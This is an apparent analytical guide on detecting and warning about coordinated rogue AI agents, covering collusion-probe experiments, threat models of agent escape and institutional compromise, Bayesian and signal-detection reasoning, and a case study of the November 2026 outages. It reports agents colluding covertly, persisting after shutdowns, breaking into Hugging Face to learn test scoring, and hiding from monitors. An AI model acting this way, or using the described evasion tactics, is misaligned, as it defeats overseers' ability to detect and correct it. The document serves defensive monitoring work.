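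Even if agents continue the work, that doesn't prove they have a joint plan. The keys that let OpenAI agents back into Artifactory on July 19 may have been left over from earlier work. A group could also hide its persistence by staying inactive for a while after a shutdown, when defenders are watching most closely.

The least reliable sign is an unexplained fall in routine incidents. A group preparing something serious might avoid minor violations that attract attention, so an incident-reporting body or a large developer would see fewer of them. But incidents also fall when developers fix a flaw, release a better-behaved model or run fewer agents, and they appear to fall when monitoring breaks or disclosures are late. Defenders can rule out some of these explanations by measuring agent-hours and staging harmless test incidents to see whether the monitoring catches them. A careful group could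 also avoid producing this sign by keeping up the usual number of minor incidents, much as Egypt kept up its military exercises before the 1973 war.

### How well detectors find colluding agents

In most experiments on detecting collusion, researchers tell some agents to collude and compare them with agents that weren't told to. A detector can then do well just by recognizing the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tests for this by adding agents that look like colluders but aren't.

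Researchers simulated 2,500 committee discussions among three to eight agents, which talked for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 of the discussions, some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the option the evidence didn't support. In others, agents used a private channel honestly, or were told to collude but refused.

Several detectors were probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms in 1 percent of the discussions without collusion and scored it before the vote.

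| Detector | Collusion attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Best available reader of the agents' public positions | 5% |
| Probe trained by a previously published method | 6% |
| Language models reading the conversation | 10% and 25% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose for themselves whether to collude | 45% |
| Probe trained to tell colluders from look-alikes | 86% |

The 86 percent is misleading, because this probe's AUC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the material the model was processing. The AUC of the probe trained on agents' own choices fell less, to 0.73.

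A reconstruction of another published detector, AcMAS, flagged 88 percent of colluders, but also 85 percent of refusers and 76 percent of honest coordinators. A detector with this weakness would be of little use against rogue agents, because by definition nobody told them to do what they are doing.

The 45 percent is therefore the more relevant result, although the researchers had invited the agents to collude in that test too. If 1 group in 1,000 were colluding, a detector with that performance would raise about 22 false alarms for every real case it caught. In another test, the researchers trained the goal into the colluders' weights instead of putting it in their instructions. The probes identified those agents almost perfectly, but they may have been detecting some other effect of the training.

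The simplest detector flagged any discussion with a vote for the colluders' option. It had an AUC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Analysts who test signs of coordination on famous incidents could likewise overrate a sign by crediting it for evidence that became available only after the harm was done.

The experiments also show why a group's messages may reveal little. In 57 percent of collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. When Rose and colleagues studied agents that colluded without instructions, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The researchers' probes, trained on instructed collusion, worked only partially on the uninstructed kind.

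An analyst also doesn't know how many agents belong to a group. Among n agents there are 2^n − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, or 1,013 for ten agents and over a billion for 30. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and strength of signal, and none of their own tests did best on every task.

Mohsin and Rahman avoid checking every group by first giving each agent a suspicion score. For any given size, the most suspicious group is simply the agents with the highest scores, so the analyst needs to compare only one group of each size. The comparison uses this formula:

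(mean score inside the group − mean score outside it) / √(1 / agents inside + 1 / agents outside)

Suppose five agents have suspicion scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. The method gives the top two together 2.9, compared with 2.0 for the top agent alone and 2.1 for the top three, so it would name the top two. The calculation is easy, but the result depends on how accurate the suspicion scores are. Probes also need access to a model's internal activity, so for a commercial model, usually only the developer can use them.

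### Twelve traces from expert interviews

Outsiders need signs that don't depend on such access. In a June 2026 study based partly on 14 expert interviews, Bollinger and colleagues developed two threat models. In one, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and accumulates money, computing power and other resources. In the other, which they call institutional compromise, an organization gives an agent legitimate access to important systems and the agent gradually exceeds its intended role. The researchers give institutional compromise priority for now because it requires only capabilities that AI systems already have.

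One paper identifies twelve observable traces and rates each for feasibility (how practical it is to detect) and value (how much it would reveal).

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations shared by users in which an AI system defies or manipulates them | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the goal requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
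| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on new infrastructure | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting from its aims | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
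| Security information about AI vendors and their software | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions, such as an attack that uses no outside suppliers | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

Timing was rated the least valuable sign because agents can easily imitate human schedules. One expert said attackers and defenders had long competed over randomized timing, and another expected a rogue agent to work during the day and stop at night. A third thought an agent with no deadline might work at an ordinary pace without trying to deceive anyone. Timing can still help identify crude cases, such as an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break.

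The experts preferred to look at what an agent produces. Human attackers usually do only as much work as necessary, whereas an AI agent might rewrite an entire codebase when changing one function would be enough. It might also use the skills of a state intelligence service to achieve something trivial. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this description, since hundreds of agents broke into a company mainly to learn how a test was scored.

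These judgments about timing and output come from only three of the 14 experts, who were answering the different question of how to tell an autonomous AI system from one that a person directs. Excessive thoroughness may not settle even that question, because an AI agent carrying out an attack for a criminal would be thorough too. It also doesn't separate coordinated agents from independent ones, since every copy of an overzealous model will be overzealous. Recurring habits in setting up infrastructure have the same weakness and may mainly identify agents that share a model.

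Network traffic may be more useful. Agents that depend on the most capable models have to send their requests to a small number of providers, and one interviewee called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But so many legitimate programs use the same services that traffic volume alone means little. Outside monitoring would probably also have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running on their developer's systems.

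Interviewees disagreed about whether software can find unusual behavior without knowing what to look for. Some thought this was the best way to detect an unfamiliar threat. A security engineer who had worked on detection said of earlier attempts that "we never really succeeded at that". The researchers note that human-written signatures for known threats have worked better.

Bollinger and colleagues say their framework has not been validated against real incidents and call the ratings working assessments. Analysts could test some of the traces against the Hugging Face intrusion, though a single case can't show how often any of them would raise a false alarm.

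### Ranking the signs

The ranking below is a judgment about how well each sign separates coordinated agents from independent ones. Where a rank is based on evidence, that evidence is documented cases of coordinated agents showing the sign. Nobody has measured how often independent agents show the same signs in comparable conditions, so even the best-supported ranks lack one of the two terms of a likelihood ratio.

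A person directing the agents could produce any of the eight signs. If the aim were to separate strategic from local coordination, pooled resources and persistence would move to the top of the ranking, especially if they continued after the agents' assigned task had ended. A group coordinating only to pass a test has little use for either once the test is over.

| Rank | Sign | What else predicts it, besides human direction | How easily agents could hide it | What the rank rests on |
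|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shared channel, with agents acting on the messages | Products that let agents communicate | Fairly easily | Evidence from several cases |
| 2 | Division of labor | Software that assigns different jobs | At some cost in efficiency | Evidence from one well-documented case, and argument |
| 3 | Acts that cost one agent and help others | Training to collaborate; ordinary faults | Easily from outsiders, less easily from the developer | Evidence from one well-documented case, and argument |
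| 4 | Pooled money or computing resources | A company paying for its own agents; one exposed login | With effort | Mostly argument |
| 5 | Persistence after individual shutdowns | An unrepaired flaw; automatic restarts | By staying inactive for a while | Mostly argument, with one ambiguous case |
| 6 | Complementary targets | Chance, when there are many incidents to compare | Easily | Argument |
| 7 | Simultaneous changes of behavior | A common cause, such as an update or outage | Very easily | Mostly argument, with one ambiguous case and expert doubts about timing |
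| 8 | An unexplained fall in routine incidents | Safer models, fewer agents, late disclosures or broken monitoring | Very easily | Argument |

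## Weighing rival explanations for a cluster of incidents

Sharing a message board and dividing up work are two of the stronger signs that a group of agents is coordinating, but both also fit a person directing a swarm. To reach a conclusion, an analyst has to write down the rival explanations, estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be under each one, and update her view of all of them. People often skip the second step. They settle on an explanation early and look for evidence that fits it without checking whether the same evidence fits the alternatives equally well, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias.

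### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, designed a method to counter this bias and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments, including things that should have happened under some explanation but didn't.
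3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and ask whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Remove items that fit every explanation equally well, and reconsider the list of explanations.
5. Judge the explanations by trying to disprove them. The strongest is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.
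6. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few items that could be mistaken or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the favorite.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

Heuer compared evidence that fits every explanation to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

Suppose the agents in a cluster of AI incidents use similar wording, act on messages in a shared channel, and divide up the work. Similar wording is consistent with all five explanations for a cluster, so Heuer would set it aside. The shared channel and the division of labor count against independent faults and a common cause, but not against human direction, local coordination or strategic coordination. The analyst can then look for evidence that would help distinguish these three, such as who launched the agents and whether they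 carried on after their task had ended.

But she can't tell from the table which of the three is most likely. Counting inconsistencies gives a weak one the same weight as a strong one, and it leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with. In such a count, strategic coordination would tie with human direction, even though researchers have documented many human-directed swarms and no strategically coordinated group.

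### Whether the method improves judgment

Intelligence agencies taught ACH for years before anyone tested it properly, and the results have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues found that it reduced confirmation bias only among participants without professional experience in intelligence analysis. In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to weigh evidence differently depending on the order in which it arrives.

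In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave analysts a fictional problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Some analysts had just learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and used it, while others from the same cohort used whatever approach they liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the other group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts, probably from the same exercise. They found that those trained in ACH did not follow all its steps, and concluded that the method may increase inconsistency and error.

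These were short exercises with few participants. Mandel and colleagues also supplied the possible answers, so the exercises couldn't test whether ACH makes an analyst think of an explanation she would have missed, which may be its main benefit. The list and the table are probably still worth using, but the experiments give little reason to trust a conclusion more because an analyst used ACH to reach it.

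Simple arithmetic helped much more. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. An organization investigating AI incidents could easily do the same if its analysts write down their estimates before discussing them.

### Combining evidence with likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule makes up for what the table lacks, because it includes both the strength of the evidence and the base rate. In terms of odds, the rule is

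odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the evidence, an analyst puts the odds that a cluster involves coordinated rogue agents, local or strategic, at 1 to 1,000. She thinks coordinated agents are 1.5 times as likely as uncoordinated ones to use similar wording, 50 times as likely to share a channel and 20 times as likely to divide labor.

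| Evidence included | Likelihood ratio | Odds of coordination | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Similar wording | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1,000 | 0.15% |
| And a shared channel | 50 | 75 to 1,000 | 7% |
| And division of labor, treated as independent | 20 | 1,500 to 1,000 | 60% |
| Or division of labor, given the channel | 5 | 375 to 1,000 | 27% |

The last two rows are alternatives. Multiplying by 20 is correct only if division of labor is just as informative when the analyst already knows the agents share a channel, and it probably isn't. Suppose 60 percent of coordinated groups divide their work, compared with 3 percent of all other clusters, which gives the ratio of 20. Those other clusters include human-directed swarms and commercial products whose agents exchange messages, and these often assign different jobs to different agents. If 12 percent of the other clusters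 with a shared channel also divide their work, the ratio falls to 5 and the final probability to 27 percent.

Analysts can easily treat related evidence as independent, which nearly always makes them too confident. They can guard against this by taking the items in order and asking how surprising each one would be to someone who already knew the earlier ones. Several news reports that all rely on one company's statement, for example, together provide little more evidence than the statement itself.

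The answer also depends heavily on the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 100 would raise the 27 percent to 79 percent, and odds of 1 to 10,000 would lower it to just under 4 percent. Since nobody has measured the odds or the ratios for AI agents, an analyst should report a range and say which assumption matters most. Here the most influential ratio is the 50 for the channel. Reducing it to 10 would lower the 27 percent to 7 percent, so finding out who set up the channel is probably the best use of the next hour.

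The 27 percent figure is the chance of any coordination, including local coordination. The chance of strategic coordination, the threat that matters most, is lower. If 1 in 20 coordinated groups had strategic aims, and the three signs were equally likely in strategic and local coordination, it would be about 1.4 percent. Whether that justifies an alarm depends on the harm at stake and the burden of a false alarm.

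### Five outages in five days

In November 2026, officials and the public had to weigh rival explanations for a real cluster. The failures weren't AI incidents as far as anyone knows, but many people suspected that they had a common cause. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Series of recent outages, disruptions concerning Georgians* lists five between November 12 and 16:

| Date | Organization | What happened |
|---|---|---|
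| November 12–13 | Microsoft | Outlook, Teams and other services failed for almost 24 hours |
| November 13 | Workday | Some customers lost access to payroll and personnel software |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Radar and radio problems halted departures nationwide for nearly five hours |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A system failure delayed departures for more than 90 minutes |
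| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Some payments and online banking slowed down for hours |

Two more outages followed on November 17, affecting some of Apple's services and a classified NSA network. Shoppers had already started stocking up, and the Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* reported that most of Costco's high-priced generators had sold out online by November 15. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, a poll published on November 24, found that 46 percent of respondents thought the failures were no coincidence.

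Homeland Security Secretary Mullin said on Fox News on the evening of November 16 that he was 98 percent sure no cyberattack was under way and that he considered each outage separate from the others, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*. He also described an unnamed contact's theory that AI programs that write and repair their own code make changes faster than older systems can cope with, and that the effects spread from one system to the next. Mullin said the theory "kind of makes sense" but offered no technical evidence for it, as Outlook India noted.

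Mullin's 98 percent figure concerned a cyberattack, so the remaining 2 percent was not his estimate of the chance that AI was responsible. The theory described an accident with a common cause, not agents working together. These distinctions soon disappeared, and the headline on Lichtenberg's article said the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI".

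Mullin said he was confident because nobody had claimed responsibility and intelligence officials had seen no suspicious traffic or "footprints" going in or out (Hindustan Times, 2026). This is fair evidence against an outside attack but much weaker evidence against rogue agents, which would have no obvious reason to claim responsibility and might already have legitimate access to the systems they damaged.

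### What investigators have established since

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, is the most detailed account of the Microsoft failure. It attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the servers that direct traffic to the company's email service. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The defect came from a change Microsoft made in July, and the Teams traffic moved about 15 hours before the main failure, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and AI tools as causes.

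On December 1, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave the agency's explanation in testimony to Congress. In his account, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a communications device in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. He returned on November 13, unaware that the main fiber-optic line had a fault, and forced the installation through. This flooded a backup line with signals, which spread across the network.

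The parties still disagree about who was at fault. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reported that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which sold the device, said it had worked as configured. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it the vendor's error and asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. The dispute matters for liability but hardly affects the search for a link between the outages, because all the accounts concern the same installation.

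Less is public about the other three:

- Workday was testing its disaster-recovery site when services there suddenly connected to live databases, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. The company shut customers out while it checked the data.
- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises. Lichtenberg cites an FBI official who traced the problem to software that the bank had released earlier that day.
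- United traced its delays to equipment problems. Pilots had reported trouble with a system that calculates an aircraft's final weight before departure.

The history of these faults is stronger evidence than any official's denial. An attacker who wanted the failures to coincide would have had to exploit a defect from July, a technician's second visit to Arkansas and a recovery test at Workday. Each of these is much easier to explain as an ordinary accident than as part of a plan. The FAA's 2023 shutdown also raised fears of a cyberattack, but contract workers had deleted critical files, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

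A common cause is harder to dismiss. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI now finds software flaws so quickly that organizations have to patch many systems at once, which puts great strain on them. The Cato Institute opinion article *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* found no single cause but attributed the bank and NSA failures to a rapid series of such patches. If hurried patching explained the whole cluster, urgent security fixes should be behind most of the failures, but none appear in the accounts from Microsoft, the FAA or Workday. JPMorgan Chase's software release could have been one, but the bank's quoted statements don't describe it that way. Hurried patching may therefore explain part of the cluster, but not all of it.

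Aging equipment and poor backups are a more general common cause. They could make outages more frequent all year, but they don't explain why so many happened in this particular week.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid and that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact. His doubt about their candor is reasonable, because most of these explanations come from the organizations that failed. JPMorgan Chase and United publicly ruled out a cyberattack but didn't say whether AI helped write the software involved. Even if it did, an AI-written bug at one company would not connect that company's failure to the others.

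The timing of an FAA announcement could easily have misled an investigator. On November 10, three days before the ground stop, the agency said it would extend an AI-supported traffic management tool to all 22 of its control centers. Outlook India reported that officials and the tool's developer said the tool played no part in the failure, and Bedford's testimony gives no reason to doubt them.

### How surprising was the cluster?

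Suppose the United States has 24 major outages a year, and they happen independently at a constant average rate. The figure is an assumption, because nobody keeps an agreed list. A five-day period would then contain 24 × 5 / 365 = 0.329 outages on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance of four or more as

1 − e^(−0.329) × (1 + 0.329 + 0.329² / 2 + 0.329³ / 6) ≈ 1 in 2,700

This figure would be right if somebody had picked November 12 to 16 in advance. But people noticed those days because of the outages, and a cluster in March would have alarmed them just as much. A year contains 73 separate five-day blocks, so the chance of a cluster in at least one of them is 2.7 percent. A cluster can also straddle two blocks, and allowing the five days to start at any moment raises the chance to about 9 percent. A scan statistic makes the same kind of correction.

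The table above lists five outages, though, and five or more are much less likely than four. The chance of that happening somewhere in the year is about 0.8 percent, or roughly 1 in 130. The assumed rate makes an even larger difference:

| Major outages a year (assumed) | Chance of four or more in some five-day period | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 24 | 9% | 0.8% |
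| 48 | 62% | 15% |

Both the rate and the count depend on the definition of a major outage. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* included Apple but left out Workday and United. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) also counted four, but over four weeks, starting with a Google Cloud failure on October 20, and suggested that the failures may not have come "at once". Anyone who counts a 90-minute delay at one airline as major has to count similar delays during the rest of the year, which raises the assumed rate. An analyst should therefore choose a definition before counting and apply it to quiet months too.

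News coverage can also make a cluster look larger than it is, as with AI incidents after the Hugging Face intrusion. Real outages may not be fully independent either. For example, many organizations may schedule upgrades for the same weeks, which would make harmless clusters more common than the table suggests.

These percentages are the chance of seeing such a cluster if outages are unrelated, not the probability that the November outages were unrelated. To estimate that probability, an analyst also has to consider the other explanations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1 percent chance in any year of a hidden common cause that would be certain to produce such a cluster. The probability that this cluster had a common cause is then about 10 percent if the analyst counts four outages and about 57 percent if she counts five. Whether she includes Workday or United could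 therefore decide which explanation she favors.

The causes established since then matter far more than the number of outages. If investigators were 50 times more likely to find five separate, detailed causes for unrelated outages than for related ones, the 57 percent would fall to about 2.5 percent, and the 10 percent to about 0.2 percent. The figure of 50 is a guess, and it may be too high while United's explanation lacks detail. An analyst following Heuer's last step would write down what could reverse the conclusion, such as evidence that the same recent update or AI tool was involved in several of the failures.

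## Setting the alert threshold and issuing the warning

The analyst whose agents shared a channel and divided up their work put the chance of any coordination at 27 percent, and of strategic coordination at about 1.4 percent. To decide whether to issue a warning, she also has to compare the harm of staying silent about a real threat with the harm of alerting people to one that doesn't exist.

### Discriminability and the decision criterion

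Signal detection theory treats the evidence in each case as a score on a single scale. Real threats tend to score higher than harmless cases, but the two ranges overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) give a simplified example in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*. Eye pressure ranges from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

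Discriminability is how far apart the two groups' scores are, relative to how much scores vary within each group. The decision criterion is the score above which the analyst raises an alert. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires better evidence.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the formulas are

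discriminability: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Swets and colleagues give illustrative figures for breast cancer screening. If doctors follow up every woman with at least a 5 percent chance of cancer, they catch 80 percent of cancers and alarm 20 percent of healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2 percent, they catch 95 percent but alarm 50 percent. By the formula, d′ is 1.68 with the strict threshold and 1.64 with the lenient one. The doctors are about equally good at telling the two groups apart in both cases, and differ almost entirely in how much evidence they demand.

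### A rule for when to alert

Suppose the threat has a probability p before the analyst considers the evidence. She should alert when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If she stays silent, she risks the cost of a miss multiplied by the probability of a threat. If she alerts, she risks the cost of a false alarm multiplied by the probability that there is no threat. Both probabilities take the evidence into account, and the rule tells her to alert when silence has the higher expected loss. In other words, she should alert when the probability of a threat exceeds

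cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose the threat has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and a miss does 200 times as much harm as a false alarm. The analyst should then alert when the likelihood ratio exceeds 999 / 200, or about 5, which corresponds to a threat probability of only 0.5 percent. By the same rule, a 1.4 percent chance of strategic coordination justifies an alarm if a miss would be at least 70 times as harmful as a false alarm.

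The rule assumes that the analyst has only two choices, to alert or not, and knows at least roughly p and the harm that a miss and a false alarm would each cause. The harm from a miss includes only what an alert would have prevented, so if people could stop just half the damage in time, the required likelihood ratio doubles. The rule also treats each decision separately, although a false alarm today may make people slower to respond next time. The analyst can add lost credibility to the harm from a false alarm, but she would have to guess how much to add.

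### Why most alerts are false

When threats are rare, most of a good test's alerts can be false, as in the earlier example of 10 threats among 1,000 clusters. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that looks for break-ins. He imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only 1 harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms will still be false. Catching only 70 percent of the intruders' records lowers the share of real alarms only from 67 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. His inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion holds whenever harmless records vastly outnumber hostile ones.

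Now suppose, again for illustration, that a coordinated AI threat is present in 1 week in 1,000. A weekly test catches 90 percent of threats and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless weeks. The share of alerts that are real is

(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

If background activity raises the false-alarm rate to 5 percent of weeks, the share of alarms that are real falls from 8 percent to 1.8 percent. At the original false-alarm rate, catching every threat would raise the share only to 9 percent, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.1 percent of weeks would raise it to 47 percent.

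A test may be worth having even if most of its alerts are wrong. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a false alarm comes about once every two years, and acting on each alert makes sense if a miss does more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. With a 5 percent rate, a false alarm comes every 20 weeks, and a miss has to do about 56 times as much harm.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all. If the analyst in the example waited for two alerts in a row before acting, and the test's errors were independent from week to week, she would be responding to a real threat 89 percent of the time. But a flawed software update can cause false alarms for weeks, so the errors probably wouldn't be independent. Waiting a week would also be too slow for anything as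 fast as the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What a busier background changes

More routine activity can make threats harder to tell from harmless cases, reduce the share of alerts that point to real threats, or take more of analysts' time, but these effects don't always occur together. In the invented example below, analysts test clusters of incidents and spend 20 hours on each alert. The quiet year has one threatening cluster and 1,000 harmless ones.

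| Background | d′ | Alerts a year | Share that are real | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 3.6 | 11 | 8% | 220 |
| Harmless clusters look more like threats | 2.9 | 51 | 1.8% | 1,020 |
| Five times as many harmless clusters | 3.6 | 51 | 1.8% | 1,020 |
| Five times as many harmless and threatening clusters | 3.6 | 55 | 8% | 1,090 |

When harmless clusters start to resemble threats, discriminability falls. The analysts could raise the criterion until false alarms returned to 1 percent, but they would then catch only 73 percent of threats instead of 90 percent. They need evidence that better distinguishes the two, such as a comparison with isolated copies of the same model. When harmless clusters only become more numerous, discriminability stays the same, and it would help more to fix the common faults that cause them or find a quicker way to dismiss them. If threats increase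 in proportion, the alerts are as trustworthy as before and the organization needs more analysts.

If a threat shows up as extra incidents, an increase in routine incidents can by itself make the threat harder to distinguish from normal variation. If routine incidents follow a Poisson distribution averaging 11 a week, ten extra incidents put a week's total 3 standard deviations above the average, but only 1.5 if the average is 44.

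Teams also miss threats when they lack the time to examine every alert. If a team examines a random half of its alerts, it will examine only 45 percent of threats, even if its test flags 90 percent of them.

### A ladder of responses

An organization can also avoid choosing between a full alarm and silence. Swets and colleagues note that a decision maker can set several thresholds at once, each for a different action. Cheap steps that are easy to undo make sense at a low probability, and expensive ones only at a high probability. Each step is worth taking when the probability of a threat exceeds

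burden if there is no threat / (that burden + extra harm prevented if there is one)

The ladder below applies this to an AI developer. The dollar amounts are invented, and "probability" means the chance that coordinated rogue agents, whether local or strategic, are causing the incidents.

| Step | Trigger | Burden if there is no threat | Extra harm prevented | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
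| Preserve logs and transcripts | Any unexplained control incident or near-miss | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Assign an analyst and ask other companies for matching records | Two incidents share an arbitrary detail, such as an odd file name | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |
| Cut the shared channel and replace exposed credentials | Agents in separate runs act on each other's messages | $500,000 | $10 million | 5% |
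| Pause the affected runs and notify possible victims | The agents also divide up the work, or regain access after a shutdown | $5 million | $30 million | 14% |
| Suspend the model for all users | The activity continues at several organizations, and nobody can find a person directing it | $200 million | $300 million | 40% |

In the earlier example, discovering the shared channel raised the probability of coordination to 7 percent, enough to justify cutting the channel. The division of labor raised it to 27 percent, enough to justify a pause.

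The triggers are observable events because on-call staff can't work through Bayes' rule in the middle of the night. Under a ladder of such triggers, OpenAI's responders would have cut off the agents' message board when they found it on June 27. But this doesn't show that the ladder works, because its triggers draw on what investigators learned from that case.

The speed at which agents act is a reason to take some steps earlier than the table suggests. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts does this by requiring whoever wants to continue to justify it. A response can also change the agents' behavior, as when OpenAI's agents replaced the message board they had lost, so responders should preserve the evidence first.

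Suspending the model is the step most sensitive to the assumed harm. If suspension would prevent $200 billion in damage, in line with Amodei's forecast, it would be worth its $200 million cost at a probability of 0.1 percent. The decision would then rest almost entirely on a damage estimate that nobody can check. Executives should debate that estimate before an incident, while they have time.

### Indicator lists

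The ladder's triggers are indicators, which are actions that analysts expect before an attack and decide in advance to watch for. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, spent most of her career on strategic warning and wrote a textbook on it in the early 1970s. The shorter, unclassified version, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), dates the first indicator lists to about 1948, when US agencies began listing what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. Analysts drew on logic, historical precedent, the adversary's military doctrine, and its behavior in recent crises. The lists were detailed, with perhaps a dozen items for mobilizing troops.

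Grabo thought highly of the work of making a list, because it forced analysts to think through an adversary's preparations step by step. She was much more cautious about using one:

- Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the items, and intelligence services will detect only some of those. The last preparations before an attack are especially hard to detect in time.
- Every crisis includes something that nobody put on the list.
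- Sorting items into early and late signs can mislead. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been at the border since May, while the preparations to crush the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took only a few days.
- People rarely consult the list. Grabo wrote that ticking off items had never produced a warning and never would.

Analysts of AI agents have less to build a list from. They can infer that a group would need computing power and some way to communicate in order to last. Developers also know what they trained their models to do, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to a doctrine. But the only coordinated behavior analysts have observed is local, so a list based on it could easily miss what a group with larger aims would do differently.

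Grabo preferred a chronology, in which analysts briefly record every unusual event by the date it happened, even if they can't yet connect it to anything. This catches events that don't fit any item on a list. It also takes a lot of work, which she thought was the main reason so few people kept one.

### Wording the warning

Grabo holds that a warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. Vague wording can easily leave him unaware of it. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* reports studies in which words such as "possibly" and "probably" meant quite different things even to people who had spent a long time discussing the same evidence. Some agencies tried assigning numbers to these words, such as 60 to 90 percent for "probable". Many analysts resisted because they thought numbers were too precise for a confused and changing situation.

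Their objection has some force, but words are particularly unhelpful for rare threats. Most people would call both a 0.2 percent chance and a 20 percent chance "unlikely", while on the ladder above the lower figure justifies saving some logs and the higher one justifies halting the runs. Grabo similarly argues that the Navy would probably have dispersed the fleet at Pearl Harbor if an attack there had been judged even 10 percent likely in early December 1941.

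Giving a range addresses much of the worry about false precision. The analyst in the example could write that the chance of coordination is about 27 percent, with a range of 4 to 79 percent depending on how common such groups are. She could add that the main alternative explanation is a person directing the agents, that finding out who set up the channel would change the estimate most, and that she recommends pausing the runs tonight.

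Grabo also warns against hiding disagreement behind a consensus. She believed that in nearly every warning failure, somebody had been right but hadn't received a proper hearing. As with the professor who predicted the attack on Pearl Harbor, her observation leaves out the minority views that turned out to be wrong. Even so, a decision maker who sees only an average estimate of 10 percent can't tell whether all the analysts agree on 10 percent or one says 50 and the others say close to zero. If the analyst who says 50 has read transcripts that the others haven't, her estimate deserves more weight.

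Grabo rejects constant worst-case warnings because analysts who issued them would soon lose their credibility. But she still wants analysts to report an improbable danger if it would be grave enough.

### When a good warning looks like a false alarm

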